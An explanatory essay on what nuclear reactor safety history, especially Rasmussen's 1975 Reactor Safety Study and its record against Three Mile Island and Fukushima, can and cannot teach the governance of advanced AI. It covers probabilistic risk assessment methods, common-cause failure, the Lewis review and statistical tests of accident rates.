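# What past technological safety failures can and cannot teach the governance of advanced AI

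## The question and where it came from

Nuclear power, aviation and spaceflight all have long records of accidents, and people who want to govern advanced artificial intelligence (AI) often turn to those records for guidance. Engineers in these industries try to estimate how likely a disaster is before one happens, and investigators usually publish an account afterward of what failed and who had warned about it. Some of that experience may apply to AI, but the lessons from a reactor meltdown may be of little use outside nuclear power.

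The disagreement took its present form in 2013 at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that studies the risks of AI. MIRI's director, Luke Muehlhauser, had published a paper with Anna Salamon in 2012. An early draft described people who had reasoned usefully about the future from little data, including Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who had directed the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC)'s *Reactor Safety Study* (1975). According to the draft, Rasmussen had correctly predicted several details of the Three Mile Island accident that earlier experts had missed. In that accident, on 28 March 1979, a reactor at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania partially melted down. The NRC, in its *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*, ranks it as the most serious accident in US commercial nuclear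 power history, though the small releases of radioactivity had no detectable effects on health.

If the draft was right, an industry that heeded Rasmussen might have avoided the accident, and careful analysis of AI might help in the same way. But Muehlhauser and Salamon had taken the example from a book on the history of Bayes' theorem and had no time to check it, so they cut the paragraph. In June 2013 Muehlhauser asked Jonah Sinick, who was doing research for MIRI, to look into the example. They published their full email exchange as *Can we know what to do about AI?* (Muehlhauser and Sinick, 2013).

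In *The WASH-1400 Reactor Safety Study* (2013), a post on Rasmussen's report, Sinick concluded that the case had little relevance to AI, for three reasons. Many people were already worried about reactor accidents, so Rasmussen had not spotted a danger that others overlooked. The issue was "highly domain specific". And the report contained a huge number of small predictions, whereas a useful precedent would have had a few salient ones. Sinick illustrated this last point with Fukushima, the Japanese plant where three reactor cores melted in March 2011 after an earthquake and tsunami knocked out their cooling. Rasmussen's team had discussed tidal waves as a possible cause of disaster, but their report ran to 21 volumes, and anyone who searches that much text after the event will probably find something that fits.

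His one concession was that the risk of reactor accidents "was not adequately addressed", but he added that this was only one of many examples of people failing to address risks.

The complaint about small predictions is generally good, but it is weaker for Three Mile Island than for Fukushima. NRC historian Thomas Wellock wrote in the agency's *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011) that Rasmussen's team had named small coolant leaks and operator error as significant contributors to the risk of a meltdown. Both occurred at Three Mile Island. A prediction about the main contributors to risk is harder to cherry-pick than a passage on tidal waves.

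The verdict also rests on very little work. On 22 June, Sinick sent his email about Rasmussen 58 minutes after one on Svante Arrhenius's climate predictions and 37 minutes before one on Leo Szilard's secret patent. Muehlhauser replied within two hours that he saw no need to dig deeper. In its published summary, MIRI described the reactor case as one of several that seemed unhelpful "upon initial investigation" and said it could not yet draw confident conclusions about the project's main questions.

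In the same correspondence, Sinick at first dismissed *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 book on resource depletion, partly because he thought it neglected the possibility of replacing one resource with another. He considered his investigation of the book complete on the day he wrote about Rasmussen. Muehlhauser pressed him to continue, which nobody did for the reactor study. Two weeks later, having read most of the book, Sinick reported that it discussed substitution at length and that his impression was now "very different".

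MIRI was also asking a narrower question than governments and AI companies are asking now. Muehlhauser had assigned Sinick to develop an objection to MIRI's own work, that nobody can know decades ahead which actions will make AI safer. Rasmussen's team, by contrast, assessed a type of plant already in use, with about 50 running in the United States. Judging an AI system that a company already operates is closer to Rasmussen's task than to the prediction decades ahead that MIRI had in mind in 2013.

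### Cores, decay heat and reactor-years

The core of a reactor is its fuel. In the plants Rasmussen's team studied, the fuel was about 100 tons of uranium inside metal rods half an inch thick and 12 feet long, standing in a steel vessel full of water. Uranium atoms split in a chain reaction and give off heat, which makes steam to drive a turbine. The water keeps the chain reaction going and carries the heat away from the fuel.

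Operators can stop a reactor's chain reaction quickly, but the radioactive fragments of split atoms keep releasing heat as they decay. This decay heat starts at a few per cent of the reactor's normal heat output and falls slowly. A plant that supplies 1,000 megawatts of electricity produces roughly three times as much heat, so a few per cent is still around a hundred megawatts. Unless something removes this heat, the fuel warms towards its melting point of about 5,000 degrees Fahrenheit (roughly 2,800 Celsius). Reactors therefore have backup cooling systems, and losing pumps, valves or electric power can wreck a reactor that has already shut down. Engineers use the term "core damage" for overheating that damages or melts the fuel, whether or not radioactivity escapes.

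Nuclear operating experience is counted in reactor-years, so 20 reactors running for 25 years make 500 reactor-years. Sinick compared the study's estimate of one core damage accident in 20,000 years of operation with the 500 years that he said had passed by the time of Three Mile Island. One reader took these for calendar years and objected that nuclear power would then have begun in the 1400s. Other readers explained the unit, and one thought the worldwide total was nearer 1,000 to 1,500. At the study's estimated rate, 100 operating reactors would have a one in 200 chance each year of a core damage accident among them.

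Counting in reactor-years also shows why a short clean record is weak evidence of safety. When the NRC published the study, reactors of the types it covered had run commercially for about 200 reactor-years without melting any fuel. If the true rate had been one accident in every 200 reactor-years, a hundred times Rasmussen's figure, the chance of seeing no accidents in that time would still have been about 37 per cent, so experience alone could not settle whether his estimate was right.

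### Accidents before the 1975 study

Muehlhauser and Salamon described Rasmussen's analysis as "written before any nuclear accidents had occurred", and Sinick quoted the line without correcting it. The line is wrong, because at least three nuclear accidents had occurred by then.

In October 1957 a fire broke out in a reactor core at Windscale in north-west England and released significant quantities of radioactive material. Sir William Penney's committee of inquiry interviewed 37 people within days and set out its findings in the *Report on the accident at Windscale No. 1 Pile*. H. J. Dunster and his colleagues described in *District Surveys following the Windscale Incident* how environmental monitoring led the authorities to restrict milk from the surrounding area for several weeks.

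On 3 January 1961 three men died at SL-1, a small prototype nuclear reactor that the US Army was developing for remote sites. According to Idaho National Laboratory, investigators concluded that one of the men had pulled out the central control rod by hand while trying to reconnect it to its drive. The rod had a history of sticking.

Then in October 1966 a loose zirconium plate blocked the flow of coolant at Fermi 1, a power reactor in Michigan, and two fuel assemblies began to melt. Operators shut the reactor down by hand, and nothing abnormal escaped into the environment, according to the NRC's site summary, *Fermi, Unit 1*. The plant took three years and nine months to restart.

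Rasmussen's team had made a more careful claim. They wrote that no accident had caused a significant release of radioactivity at a commercial nuclear plant in the United States, and that no fuel had melted in reactors of the type they considered. This wording excluded Windscale, which was British, and SL-1, which belonged to the Army. Fermi 1 comes closest to a counterexample, since *A Brief History of Nuclear Accidents Worldwide*, from the Union of Concerned Scientists, describes it as a commercially operating plant. But it released nothing abnormal, and it was a sodium-cooled breeder reactor, whereas the study covered only water-cooled designs. Each qualification excluded a real accident, and other people dropped the qualifications as they retold the story. MIRI's summary makes the milder claim that no "nuclear power plant disasters" had yet occurred. That is easier to defend, though three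 deaths at a prototype power reactor count somewhat against it.

Reactor engineers had a fire, a fatal accident and a partial melting to learn from, as well as years of data on pumps and valves. Rasmussen was trying to estimate the frequency of a rare event in a family of machines that had already gone wrong in several ways. That is still difficult, but Muehlhauser and Salamon had offered the case as foresight about something without precedent, which made it attractive as a model for AI. The corrected case gives less support to the idea that analysts can foresee the first accident of a new technology.

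### Three separate questions

Sinick and Muehlhauser's argument involved three separate questions. The first was whether Rasmussen got Three Mile Island right, which concerns how reliable experts are within a narrow technical field. The second was whether his success or failure matters for AI, which depends on what carries over from one field to another. The third, raised by Sinick's concession, was why people leave known risks alone, and neither of them pursued it in the reactor case.

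Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. Sinick's notes for the project, on Nate Silver's book *The Signal and the Noise*, contain an example. Weather forecasters are well calibrated, meaning that the probabilities they state match how often the weather they predict arrives. Yet before Hurricane Katrina struck New Orleans in 2005, the local government did not listen to them early enough, and residents did not take the warning seriously enough. We also can't infer much about reactor analysts from the forecasters' skill, because forecasters, unlike reactor analysts, find out every day whether they were right.

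Conversely, people can act on a risk they cannot estimate. Bartel (2016), in *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study*, recounts how the physicist Edward Teller and his committee of safety advisers proposed an empty zone around each of the government's early reactors without waiting for an estimate of the probability of an accident. The zone's radius in miles would be 0.01 times the square root of the reactor's power in kilowatts, or five miles for a reactor of 250,000 kilowatts. The committee argued that nobody knew enough to allow people any closer. The rule soon proved unworkable, even at the remote Hanford site in Washington state.

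The early reactor industry gives reason to doubt the reliability of experts. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) describes a dispute over how likely a reactor was to fail to shut down when a routine disturbance required it. General Electric, which made reactors, put the odds at less than one in 400 trillion. Experts in the United States, Canada and Britain put them between one in 100 and one in 10,000. The estimates differed by a factor of billions, so at least one side was badly wrong. Three sorts of evidence can show how common such errors are: the assumptions inside a risk model, comparisons of past estimates with what later happened, and controlled tests in which experts estimate values that researchers already know. Accident reports are a poor guide here because each starts from a case in which something went wrong.

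Whether a lesson from a past failure applies to advanced AI depends on the kind of lesson. A domain-specific lesson, such as which pipe break most often damages a reactor core, depends on the physics, data or institutions of one technology. A general lesson, such as that assessors need to be independent of those they assess, is one that people claim holds across technologies, though it may not.

Even two reactors may have less in common than they seem to. In April 1986, seven years after the Three Mile Island accident, a reactor at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine exploded during a safety test and spread radioactive material across much of Europe. Sinick suggested that Chernobyl would show that the American accident was no fluke if both had the same cause. They had different causes, and as readers of his post pointed out, the Chernobyl reactor was a Soviet design without a containment building,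 the sealed structure that surrounds a Western reactor to hold in radioactivity.

Yet Sinick's term "domain specific" fits the study's findings much better than its method. Rasmussen's team relied on fault trees, diagrams that work back from a system's failure to the combinations of broken parts that would cause it. Wellock traces these to Bell Labs, which developed them in 1962 for the US ballistic missile programme. The method had therefore already moved from missiles to reactors before anyone asked whether it could be applied to AI. That move doesn't prove that the method worked equally well for reactors. Bartel notes that NASA was backing away from fault trees, because of the large uncertainties in their numbers, at about the time the nuclear industry was adopting them.

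The best evidence on this question comes from tracking what a method did when a new industry adopted it. Lists of similarities are weaker evidence. *How well will policy-makers handle AGI?*, a companion project by MIRI, lists six ways a historical case could resemble the arrival of artificial general intelligence, including that the world has little experience of the threat and that a good outcome needs difficult global coordination. Such a list can help in choosing cases, but readers can still draw the wrong lesson from a case that meets all six conditions.

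The many examples of known risks going unaddressed are a better reason to study why this happens than to move on, as Sinick did. A pattern that recurs in unrelated industries may offer a general lesson, whether or not the technical details carry over. In the mid-1960s, for example, the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power before the NRC existed, commissioned new estimates of the consequences of the worst reactor accidents. The estimated consequences were worse than in its earlier study because reactors had grown. According to Wellock, the commission did not publish the results. MIRI's companion project found other mechanisms in the 2008 financial crisis: overconfidence, neglect of unlikely but extreme losses, and dangers that no agency was responsible for. Sinick drew these from a single book, so they are suggestions to test.

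Accident inquiries are the richest source on why organisations disregard warnings, because investigators can obtain memos and question the people who made the decisions. Writers on the subject most readily cite the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after its launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. But inquiries convene only after the danger has proved real. Researchers also need the warnings that organisations acted on and the alarms that came to nothing, and far fewer people have collected those. A reader of Sinick's introduction to his project, *Can we know what to do about AI?* (2013), made the same objection to MIRI's list of historical predictions, arguing that many of them are famous because they were prescient or influential, so the share that succeeded means almost nothing.

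## How the 1975 Reactor Safety Study estimated accident risk

Until the 1970s, American regulators had no credible figure for how likely a reactor was to melt down. They relied on a list of design-basis accidents, which were faults that engineers considered plausible, such as the loss of outside electric power or the rupture of a large coolant pipe. A company that wanted to build a plant had to show that its safety systems could cope with each one. It did not have to design for events considered implausible, such as a meteor strike. Designers could use the list to decide what to build, but nobody could use it to work out how much risk remained, or whether a few minor faults together might be worse than a listed accident.

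Some engineers had wanted to calculate the odds much earlier. Bartel describes a 1953 memorandum in which the head of statistics at General Electric's Hanford works proposed treating a disaster as a chain of small malfunctions and mistakes, estimating the probability of each, and combining the results. Eight months later the company realised that it could not get realistic numbers this way. Its staff struggled to imagine every way a reactor could fail, and its statisticians and reactor engineers did not know each other's fields. In 1964 General Electric admitted that it still had no working model.

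### The withheld update

The Atomic Energy Commission issued its first large study of civilian reactor accidents, WASH-740, in 1957. Congress was considering a law to compensate the public after an accident and needed an upper limit on the damage, so researchers at Brookhaven National Laboratory concentrated on the worst case. Their results were alarming, but they had no method for calculating how likely the worst case was. They asked experts, some of whom refused to give a number because doing so would suggest that the likelihood could be known.

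In 1964 Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy asked whether it was time to revise the earlier study. Frank Pittman, the commission's head of reactor research, warned that applying the same methods to larger reactors might give worse results. The committee was not satisfied, so the commission began an update, which did give worse results.

The commission then hired the Research Planning Corporation, a Californian firm, to estimate probabilities that would put the damage in context. It put the chance of a catastrophic accident at between one in 100 million and one in 10 million billion a year. At the lower probability, a reactor would run on average for about 700,000 times the age of the universe before a major accident. The commission concluded that it could not salvage the update with such numbers, and it traced much of the error to failures that share a cause. It gave the Joint Committee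 the gist but withheld the report.

Very low estimates remained in use after this episode. In 1971, commission staff were using a figure of one in 100 million per reactor-year for a severe accident, and people in the field often quoted one in a million for a core melt.

In 1970 Mike Gravel, a senator from Alaska, asked to see the update. The commission refused but promised a new study, which became Rasmussen's. Skeptics could therefore point out that the commission had offered the study in place of a report it was withholding. Rasmussen had some independence, since he came from a university and the commission gave him no direction beyond a general charter. But his staff director, Saul Levine, and several other team members were commission employees, and the team did much of its work at the commission's headquarters.

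### Event trees, fault trees and failure rates

Work on the study began in the summer of 1972. Stephen Hanauer, the commission adviser who recruited Rasmussen, had doubted that there were enough data on failures. Rasmussen warned him that the results might be quite inaccurate, and Hanauer answered that they might have to learn by trying. The study took three years, about 60 people and four million dollars. In October 1975 the NRC, which had by then taken over reactor regulation, published the final report as WASH-1400. It was the first full probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) of nuclear plants. A PRA calculates how often a system will fail, and with what consequences, from the failure rates of its parts.

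The team studied one reactor at each of two plants, Surry in Virginia and Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania. The Surry reactor is a pressurised water reactor, which keeps its cooling water liquid under high pressure and makes steam in a separate circuit. The Peach Bottom reactor boils water inside the reactor vessel.

Only melting fuel could release a large amount of radioactivity, so the team began by listing faults that might lead to a melt. These were either breaks that let coolant escape or disturbances, called transients, that force the reactor to shut down, after which the plant must remove the decay heat. Unplanned shutdowns happened about ten times a year at a typical reactor. The team estimated that breaks more than six inches wide would happen once in 10,000 reactor-years.

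For each starting fault, the Reactor Safety Study drew an event tree, a branching diagram that follows the fault through the success or failure of each safety system. After a large pipe break, the plant needs electric power, emergency cooling for the core, equipment that removes radioactivity from the air inside the building, and an intact containment. Four systems that can each work or fail give 16 paths, but about half are impossible because none of the other systems can work without electric power. The frequency of any remaining path is the frequency of the starting fault multiplied by the probability of each failure along the way. The study counted a system that only partly worked as a failure, and it assumed that a core that began to melt would melt completely.

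The team still needed a probability for each branch. Whole safety systems had failed too rarely to leave useful statistics, so the team used fault trees to trace a system's failure to the parts that could cause it. The report's example is a loss of power to the safety systems, which need alternating current for energy and direct current for the controls. Losing either current causes this failure, so their probabilities add. If each fails once in 1,000 times, the safety systems lose power about twice in 1,000. Alternating current fails only if the outside grid and the plant's diesel generators both fail, so those probabilities multiply, provided the two failures are independent. The team continued down each tree until they reached parts with a record of failures, such as pumps and valves.

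Reactors alone had not run long enough to supply those records, so the team also used data from coal and oil plants, chemical works and other industries. It raised the estimated failure rates for parts that would have to work in hot steam or radiation. For most rates, the high end of the estimated range was 10 or 100 times the low end, and for a few it was 1,000 times. A computer drew a random value from each range, combined the values and repeated the process many times to produce a range for the whole system. Data on human error were even sparser, so the team relied partly on judgement. It argued that risk assessment could tolerate a tenfold error or more, because nuclear accidents were so unlikely that the conclusion would often be the same.

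The Reactor Safety Study multiplied three estimates to get the frequency of one of the main accident sequences at Surry. A transient that began with the loss of outside power happened about 0.2 times a year. The backup feedwater system, needed to remove the decay heat, would then fail in about 1.5 of every 10,000 cases. In one case out of five, outside power would stay off for more than about an hour, so the normal equipment could not take over in time. The product, 0.2 × 0.00015 × 0.2, is six core melts per million reactor-years.

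The middle number depended on a peculiarity of the Surry plant. With outside power available, the feedwater system would fail only 0.4 times in 10,000. Without outside power, some of the pumps relied on diesel generators. Surry's two reactors shared one of these generators, so one reactor might have to do without it. Regulators were already discouraging this arrangement at new plants. The finding is so domain-specific that it may not hold even for another pressurised water reactor.

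To estimate the harm from core melts, the team sorted the accident sequences at each plant into a few categories of radioactive release and combined these with weather records and census data. They worked through 140,000 combinations of release, weather and exposed population, and assumed that people downwind within about 25 miles would evacuate. They left sabotage out of the totals because they could find no convincing way to estimate its probability.

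### Failures with a shared cause

Multiplying probabilities is valid only if the failures are independent, and in a power plant they often are not. Two pumps may have the same manufacturing defect, stand in the same flooded room or depend on the same careless mechanic. When supposedly independent parts fail for one shared reason, engineers call it common-cause failure (Rasmussen's team wrote "common mode").

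Suppose that once every ten years, a reactor has a fault that requires backup cooling. It has two backup pumps, either of which can cool the core alone, and each pump fails one in every 100 times it is needed. If the pumps fail independently, both fail one in every 10,000 times, so the core overheats 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.00001 times a year, or once in 100,000 years.

Now suppose that 10 per cent of each pump's failures come from a cause that disables both. Each pump still fails once in 100 demands, so its own record is unchanged. But the shared cause disables both pumps once in 1,000 demands, a probability of 0.001. Separate failures that coincide add 0.009 × 0.009, or about 0.00008. Together, these make both pumps fail in about 0.00108 of demands, and the core overheats about once in 9,300 years.

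| Share of pump failures with a common cause | Both pumps fail, per demand | Core overheats |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 10,000 | once in 100,000 years |
| 1% | about 1 in 5,000 | once in about 50,000 years |
| 10% | about 1 in 925 | once in about 9,300 years |
| All | 1 in 100 | once in 1,000 years |

The estimated frequency varies a hundredfold, although the pumps are the same in every row of the table. Adding a third pump would cut the frequency to once in 10 million years if all three were independent, but only from once in 9,300 years to about once in 10,000 if the shared cause disables all three. An operator could not quickly learn from experience which row is right. Even if the shared cause accounted for 10 per cent of each pump's failures, an operator who tested both pumps every month would see them fail together only about once in 77 years.

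The team knew that this mistake had spoiled earlier estimates and put much of their effort into avoiding it. They included known dependencies in the event trees, calculated how much difference an overlooked one could make, and rechecked the most important sequences by hand. They found an example at Surry, where two valves in a row separated the reactor's cooling water, at 2,250 pounds per square inch, from an emergency cooling system designed for 600. If one valve stuck open, nobody would know, and the plant would keep running with only the other. If that one then burst, the emergency system would almost certainly rupture too, at a point outside the containment. This one event would drain the reactor, disable equipment meant to deal with the leak, and let radioactivity escape into the open air.

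The Reactor Safety Study estimated that this joint valve failure would occur about four times in a million reactor-years. It contributed little to the total probability of a core melt, but it was the main contributor to the probability of a large release at Surry. The study calculated that testing each valve separately every month would make the joint failure about 20 times less likely. A finding like this is useful even if the overall risk figure is wrong, because the remedy is cheap and does not depend on that figure being exact.

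Where the study team had no such knowledge of the plant, it had to guess. For an earthquake as strong as the plants were designed to survive, the team put the chance of disabling any one safety system at one in 1,000. A core melt generally required two systems to fail. The chance of losing both was one in a million if the failures were independent and one in 1,000 if they were completely dependent. The team used the geometric mean, about three in 100,000, with an uncertainty of a factor of 30 in either direction.

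The guess about dependence mattered less for earthquakes than these figures suggest. Most of the calculated risk came from stronger shaking, in which the team gave each system a 2 to 10 per cent chance of failing. The more likely each failure is, the less difference dependence makes to the chance of losing both systems. Complete dependence would have raised the earthquake total for reactors on firm ground about fivefold, to three in 10 million reactor-years, still far below the risk from pipe leaks. The estimate of how well the equipment would withstand shaking is a bigger worry, because the team found the detailed seismic design deficient in some areas when they checked the two plants.

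The analysts had a general reply to critics who thought common-cause failure made the study hopeless. In many of the important sequences, only one safety system had to fail, and a single faulty part or human error could often disable it. Shared causes can make two failures as likely as one, but they don't add to the risk where one failure is already enough. This is a good argument about the sequences in the trees, but it doesn't address shared causes that the analysts left out or dismissed.

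The Reactor Safety Study team had judged that large electrical fires would add little to the risk, and had not calculated their effect in the draft report of August 1974. In March 1975, a fire burned through electrical cables at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama. The team then used that fire to estimate that fires would cause about one core melt in 100,000 reactor-years, a fifth of the figure for all other causes combined. They decided that this was within their margin of error and that their original judgement still held, though they conceded that one fire might not be typical. Another reader could as easily conclude that the draft had left out a substantial risk, which the team calculated only after an accident drew attention to it.

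### Small leaks and large pipe breaks

The final report gives a core melt frequency of six in 100,000 reactor-years for Surry and three in 100,000 for Peach Bottom. The average for the two reactor types is five in 100,000, or one in 20,000. Later accounts disagree about the average, probably because the 1974 draft gave it as six in 100,000, or about one in 17,000. The team also gave an upper bound of three in 10,000 and wrote that the true value would "almost certainly" not exceed it.

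The breakdown by type of accident was more surprising than the total. Regulators had treated the rupture of a large coolant pipe as the worst accident a plant had to be designed to withstand. The study found that at Surry, leaks through holes half an inch to two inches wide posed a greater risk.

| Width of break at Surry | Breaks per million reactor-years | Core melts per million reactor-years |
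|---|---|---|
| More than 6 inches | 100 | 3 |
| 2 to 6 inches | 300 | 6 |
| ½ inch to 2 inches | 1,000 | 20 |

Small leaks were ten times as common as large breaks, and the emergency pumps for small leaks were not much more reliable than those for large breaks. Large breaks contributed almost nothing to the risk at Peach Bottom, where most of it came from failing to stop the chain reaction or remove decay heat after an ordinary disturbance. People also affected the risk more than the design-basis approach had allowed for. Operator errors, and mistakes or downtime during testing and maintenance, were important in roughly half of the safety systems. After a large break at Surry, for example, an operator would have to realign the emergency cooling system partway through, and the chance of doing this wrong largely determined how likely the system was to fail.

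A ranking like this can be right even when errors make the total badly wrong. If all the failure rates were three times too low, small leaks would still rank first. But the order was uncertain, because the team gave its estimate for large breaks an error band of about a factor of ten, and the top of that band was higher than the central estimate for small leaks.

The team concluded that most core melts would kill nobody outside the plant. About one in 170 would cause more than ten early deaths (those within a year or so). The worst case they reported was 3,300 early deaths, with a probability of about one in a billion per reactor-year.

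The public learned of these results mainly through an executive summary, whose graphs compared the risks from 100 reactors with those from plane crashes, dam failures and hurricanes. According to the summary, the reactors were about as likely to kill 1,000 people as a meteor was. Dixy Lee Ray, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, had told Congress in 1974 that a major accident was about as likely as drawing four of a kind at poker twice. Critics objected that the odds of a reactor accident, unlike those in poker, were not known exactly.

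The graphs also left out most of the expected deaths because they counted only early ones. For an accident with a one-in-a-million chance per reactor-year, the team expected fewer than ten early deaths but about 170 fatal cancers a year. Most of the cancers would appear between 10 and 40 years after the accident, for a total of roughly 5,000. The team gave the cancer estimates separately in the summary and explained in a footnote that comparable figures for delayed deaths did not exist for the other kinds of accident.

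### The Lewis review and the industry's reply

The 1974 draft drew about 1,800 pages of comments from some 90 organisations and individuals. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Analysis of Comments on the Draft WASH-1400 Report* (1975) describes what the study team changed. The average estimate of fatal cancers rose about sevenfold, more than the factor of three that the draft had allowed for error, mainly because the draft had used a wrong value for how quickly radioactive caesium weathers away. The team classed the large majority of the comments as needing no response.

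Complaints continued after the final report came out. In 1977 Morris Udall, chair of the House committee holding hearings on the study, wrote to the NRC that many people believed the report's presentation made its findings seem more certain than they were. He wanted an independent group to write a new summary. The NRC instead commissioned a technical review from seven experts led by Harold Lewis, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Barbara.

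Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) strongly endorsed the method in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*. They credited Rasmussen's team with making the study of reactor safety more rational, mapping many accident sequences, and showing how to estimate their risk where suitable data exist. They also thought the NRC should learn from the results, because its regulations paid too little attention to transients, small leaks and human error.

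The reviewers criticised the numbers much more strongly. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's summary, they could not determine whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low, but believed that the error bounds were in general "greatly understated". The study team had not dealt properly with earthquakes, fires or human error, and had considered accidents only at full power, although a reactor also needs cooling when shut down. The weather model was suspect and the assumptions about evacuation were too optimistic, which could have lowered the estimated number of deaths. Budnitz later added that the team had examined only two reactors and that the executive summary claimed far more than such a study could support.

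Some of the criticism was about how the team had worked. Lewis's group found the report so unclear that outsiders had trouble following its reasoning, which had crippled many attempts at peer review. In some cases Rasmussen's staff had ignored or evaded sound objections. Outsiders can't easily correct an estimate without tracing where it came from, and an estimate from a risk model with thousands of accident paths is hard to trace even with the modelers' help.

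Lewis explained the verdict on television in The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*. He said his group had no reason to think Rasmussen's team had overstated or understated the risk of an accident, but was sure the team had greatly understated its uncertainty. He thought Rasmussen agreed. When he briefed the NRC's commissioners in early 1979, he said more bluntly that the uncertainties were so large that the study could not help him say anything useful about civilian reactors.

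That remark goes further than his group's report, which had found the study useful for deciding what regulators should pay attention to. About 40 years after the study, Budnitz thought that Rasmussen's team had missed no important accident sequence and that its frequency estimates were roughly right. He attributed the errors to a shortage of data and experiments.

In January 1979, two months before the Three Mile Island accident gave the study its first real test, the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary. The commissioners said that the summary did not adequately convey the full consequences of accidents or the uncertainty in their probabilities, that the peer review had been inadequate, and that nobody should use the absolute risk figures uncritically. They still thought the study offered important insights. Newspapers reported a broader withdrawal, and *The New York Times*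 ran the headline "Nuclear Agency Revokes Support for Safety Study". Bartel writes that Levine, who by then directed the NRC's research, responded with new work on earthquakes, fires and human error, the areas that Lewis's group had found weakest.

The electricity industry's Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) defended the numbers. It had already published reviews of the study, and it now issued a report comparing them with Lewis's. The two sides agreed on most points but not on whether the results might be too low. EPRI maintained that the results were most likely too high by a factor of 12, and that they could be too low by a factor of less than four. A factor of four would raise the core melt estimate to one in 5,000 reactor-years. Rasmussen's own upper bound was higher, at about one in 3,300.

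The same report estimated that the study's error bars were 13 times too small, so the industry accepted Lewis's main criticism. It is hard to see how analysts who thought the study had underestimated its uncertainty so badly could be so confident about the upper limit on the risk. They also had a stake in the study. Science Applications, Inc., which produced the report for EPRI, had helped Rasmussen's team analyse their data and put numbers on their fault trees and event trees.

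## Accident estimates compared with the record of reactors and the space shuttle

Each accident shows whether the analysts who assessed the risk had identified the sequence of events that led to it, and the number of accidents over the years shows whether their estimate of the frequency was about right. An analyst may know exactly how a reactor could fail and still be wrong by a factor of ten about how often it will.

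### The paths to Three Mile Island and Fukushima

The Three Mile Island accident began when the pumps that fed water to the plant's steam generators stopped. The reactor shut down. Backup pumps should have taken over, but a maintenance error kept them from working. Pressure rose and a relief valve opened as designed, but then stuck open while the control panel indicated that it had closed. Coolant escaped, and the operators, misled by their instruments, turned off pumps that the core needed.

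A valve stuck open is a small leak, which Rasmussen's team had ranked as a greater risk than a large pipe break. The two faults need different equipment. After a large break, the pressure collapses and low-pressure pumps can flood the core with water. After a small one, the pressure stays high, so the plant needs pumps that can force in a smaller volume against it. Rasmussen's team had also expected the containment to hold after most core melts, and at Three Mile Island it largely did.

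The team missed what the operators did. Bartel notes that the study's analysis of the Surry plant had no sequence in which someone misread a meter and switched off pumps that were needed. Specialists in human reliability call this an error of commission. Errors of omission, in which someone skips a required step, are easier to put in a fault tree because the plant's written procedures list the steps that someone might skip, while nobody has a list of all the wrong things an operator might do.

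The reactors also differed in design. Surry had a Westinghouse reactor and Three Mile Island a Babcock & Wilcox one with different steam generators, so Bartel thinks the accident sequences are not directly comparable. This partly excuses what the team missed, but it should also reduce the credit they get for finding that small leaks were the main danger, since they found this at one plant and it turned out to matter at another they had not studied.

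Fukushima is a similar case. The Reactor Safety Study had identified the loss of outside power followed by the loss of backup power as an important path to a core melt, though the NRC did not issue a rule on it until 1988. At Fukushima, the backup power worked after the earthquake but failed when the tsunami arrived. The study's team had not foreseen a single tsunami causing this sequence at three reactors. The study did not cover accidents like Chernobyl, which involved a Soviet design and errors of commission by its operators. This evidence suggests that the analysts were better at finding a plant's weak points than at anticipating what would cause them to fail.

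### One accident in 500 reactor-years

The standard test of an accident frequency uses the Poisson distribution, which assumes that accidents happen independently and at a steady average rate. The expected number of accidents, *m*, is that rate multiplied by the reactor-years. The chance of seeing none is e^−m, and the chance of seeing exactly *k* is e^−m × m^k / k!.

The Reactor Safety Study estimated one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years. American reactors had run for about 500 reactor-years before Three Mile Island, so at that rate the chance of at least one core melt in that time was about 2.5 per cent. At the study's upper bound of three per 10,000 reactor-years, the chance was 14 per cent. Either the study underestimated the risk or the industry was unlucky.

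That calculation counts reactor-years only up to the accident, which makes the rate look as high as possible. The United States has since run roughly 100 reactors for 47 years without another core melt, which brings the total to about 5,000 reactor-years. At the study's rate, the chance of at least one melt in that time is 22 per cent, which is too high to justify rejecting the estimate.

The quiet decades do not confirm the estimate either. One accident in 5,000 reactor-years is statistically compatible (at the usual 95 per cent level) with any true rate from about one in 200,000 to one in 900 reactor-years. The industry also introduced full-scale control room simulators and new emergency instructions after the accident, so the later record partly reflects changed plants and might have been worse without those changes.

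### The world count

*Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, a paper by Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett written partly at NASA's safety office, counts three core melt accidents (Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima) in 15,080 commercial reactor-years worldwide by the end of 2012. That is about one accident per 5,000 reactor-years, four times the rate that Rasmussen's team had estimated.

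The total number of reactor-years has grown since, and no further power reactor has melted down. Foro Nuclear's *Nuclear power around the world* lists 413 reactors in operation at the end of 2025, and GRS, a German reactor safety organisation, gives 415. If about that many ran throughout this period, the world had accumulated roughly 21,000 reactor-years by the end of 2026.

The table gives the chance of at least as many accidents as happened, under two assumed rates. The lower rate, one in 20,000, is Rasmussen's average. The higher rate, one in 10,000, is the cautious end of the range plant assessments usually give.

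| Core melts counted | 15,000 reactor-years, rate 1 in 10,000 | 15,000 reactor-years, rate 1 in 20,000 | 21,000 reactor-years, rate 1 in 10,000 | 21,000 reactor-years, rate 1 in 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (Fukushima as one) | 19% | 4% | 35% | 9% |
| 5 (Fukushima as three) | 2% | 0.1% | 6% | 0.4% |
| 11 (with early reactors) | 1 in 1.8 million | 1 in 1.9 billion | 1 in 77,000 | 1 in 61 million |

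At a rate of one accident in 10,000 reactor-years, 1.5 accidents would have been expected by 2012, so the three that were counted are no great surprise. Rasmussen's figure implied only a 4 per cent chance of three or more by then. By 2026 that chance had risen to 9 per cent because another 14 years had passed without an accident. Since the result changes this much without a new accident, it is weak evidence against his figure.

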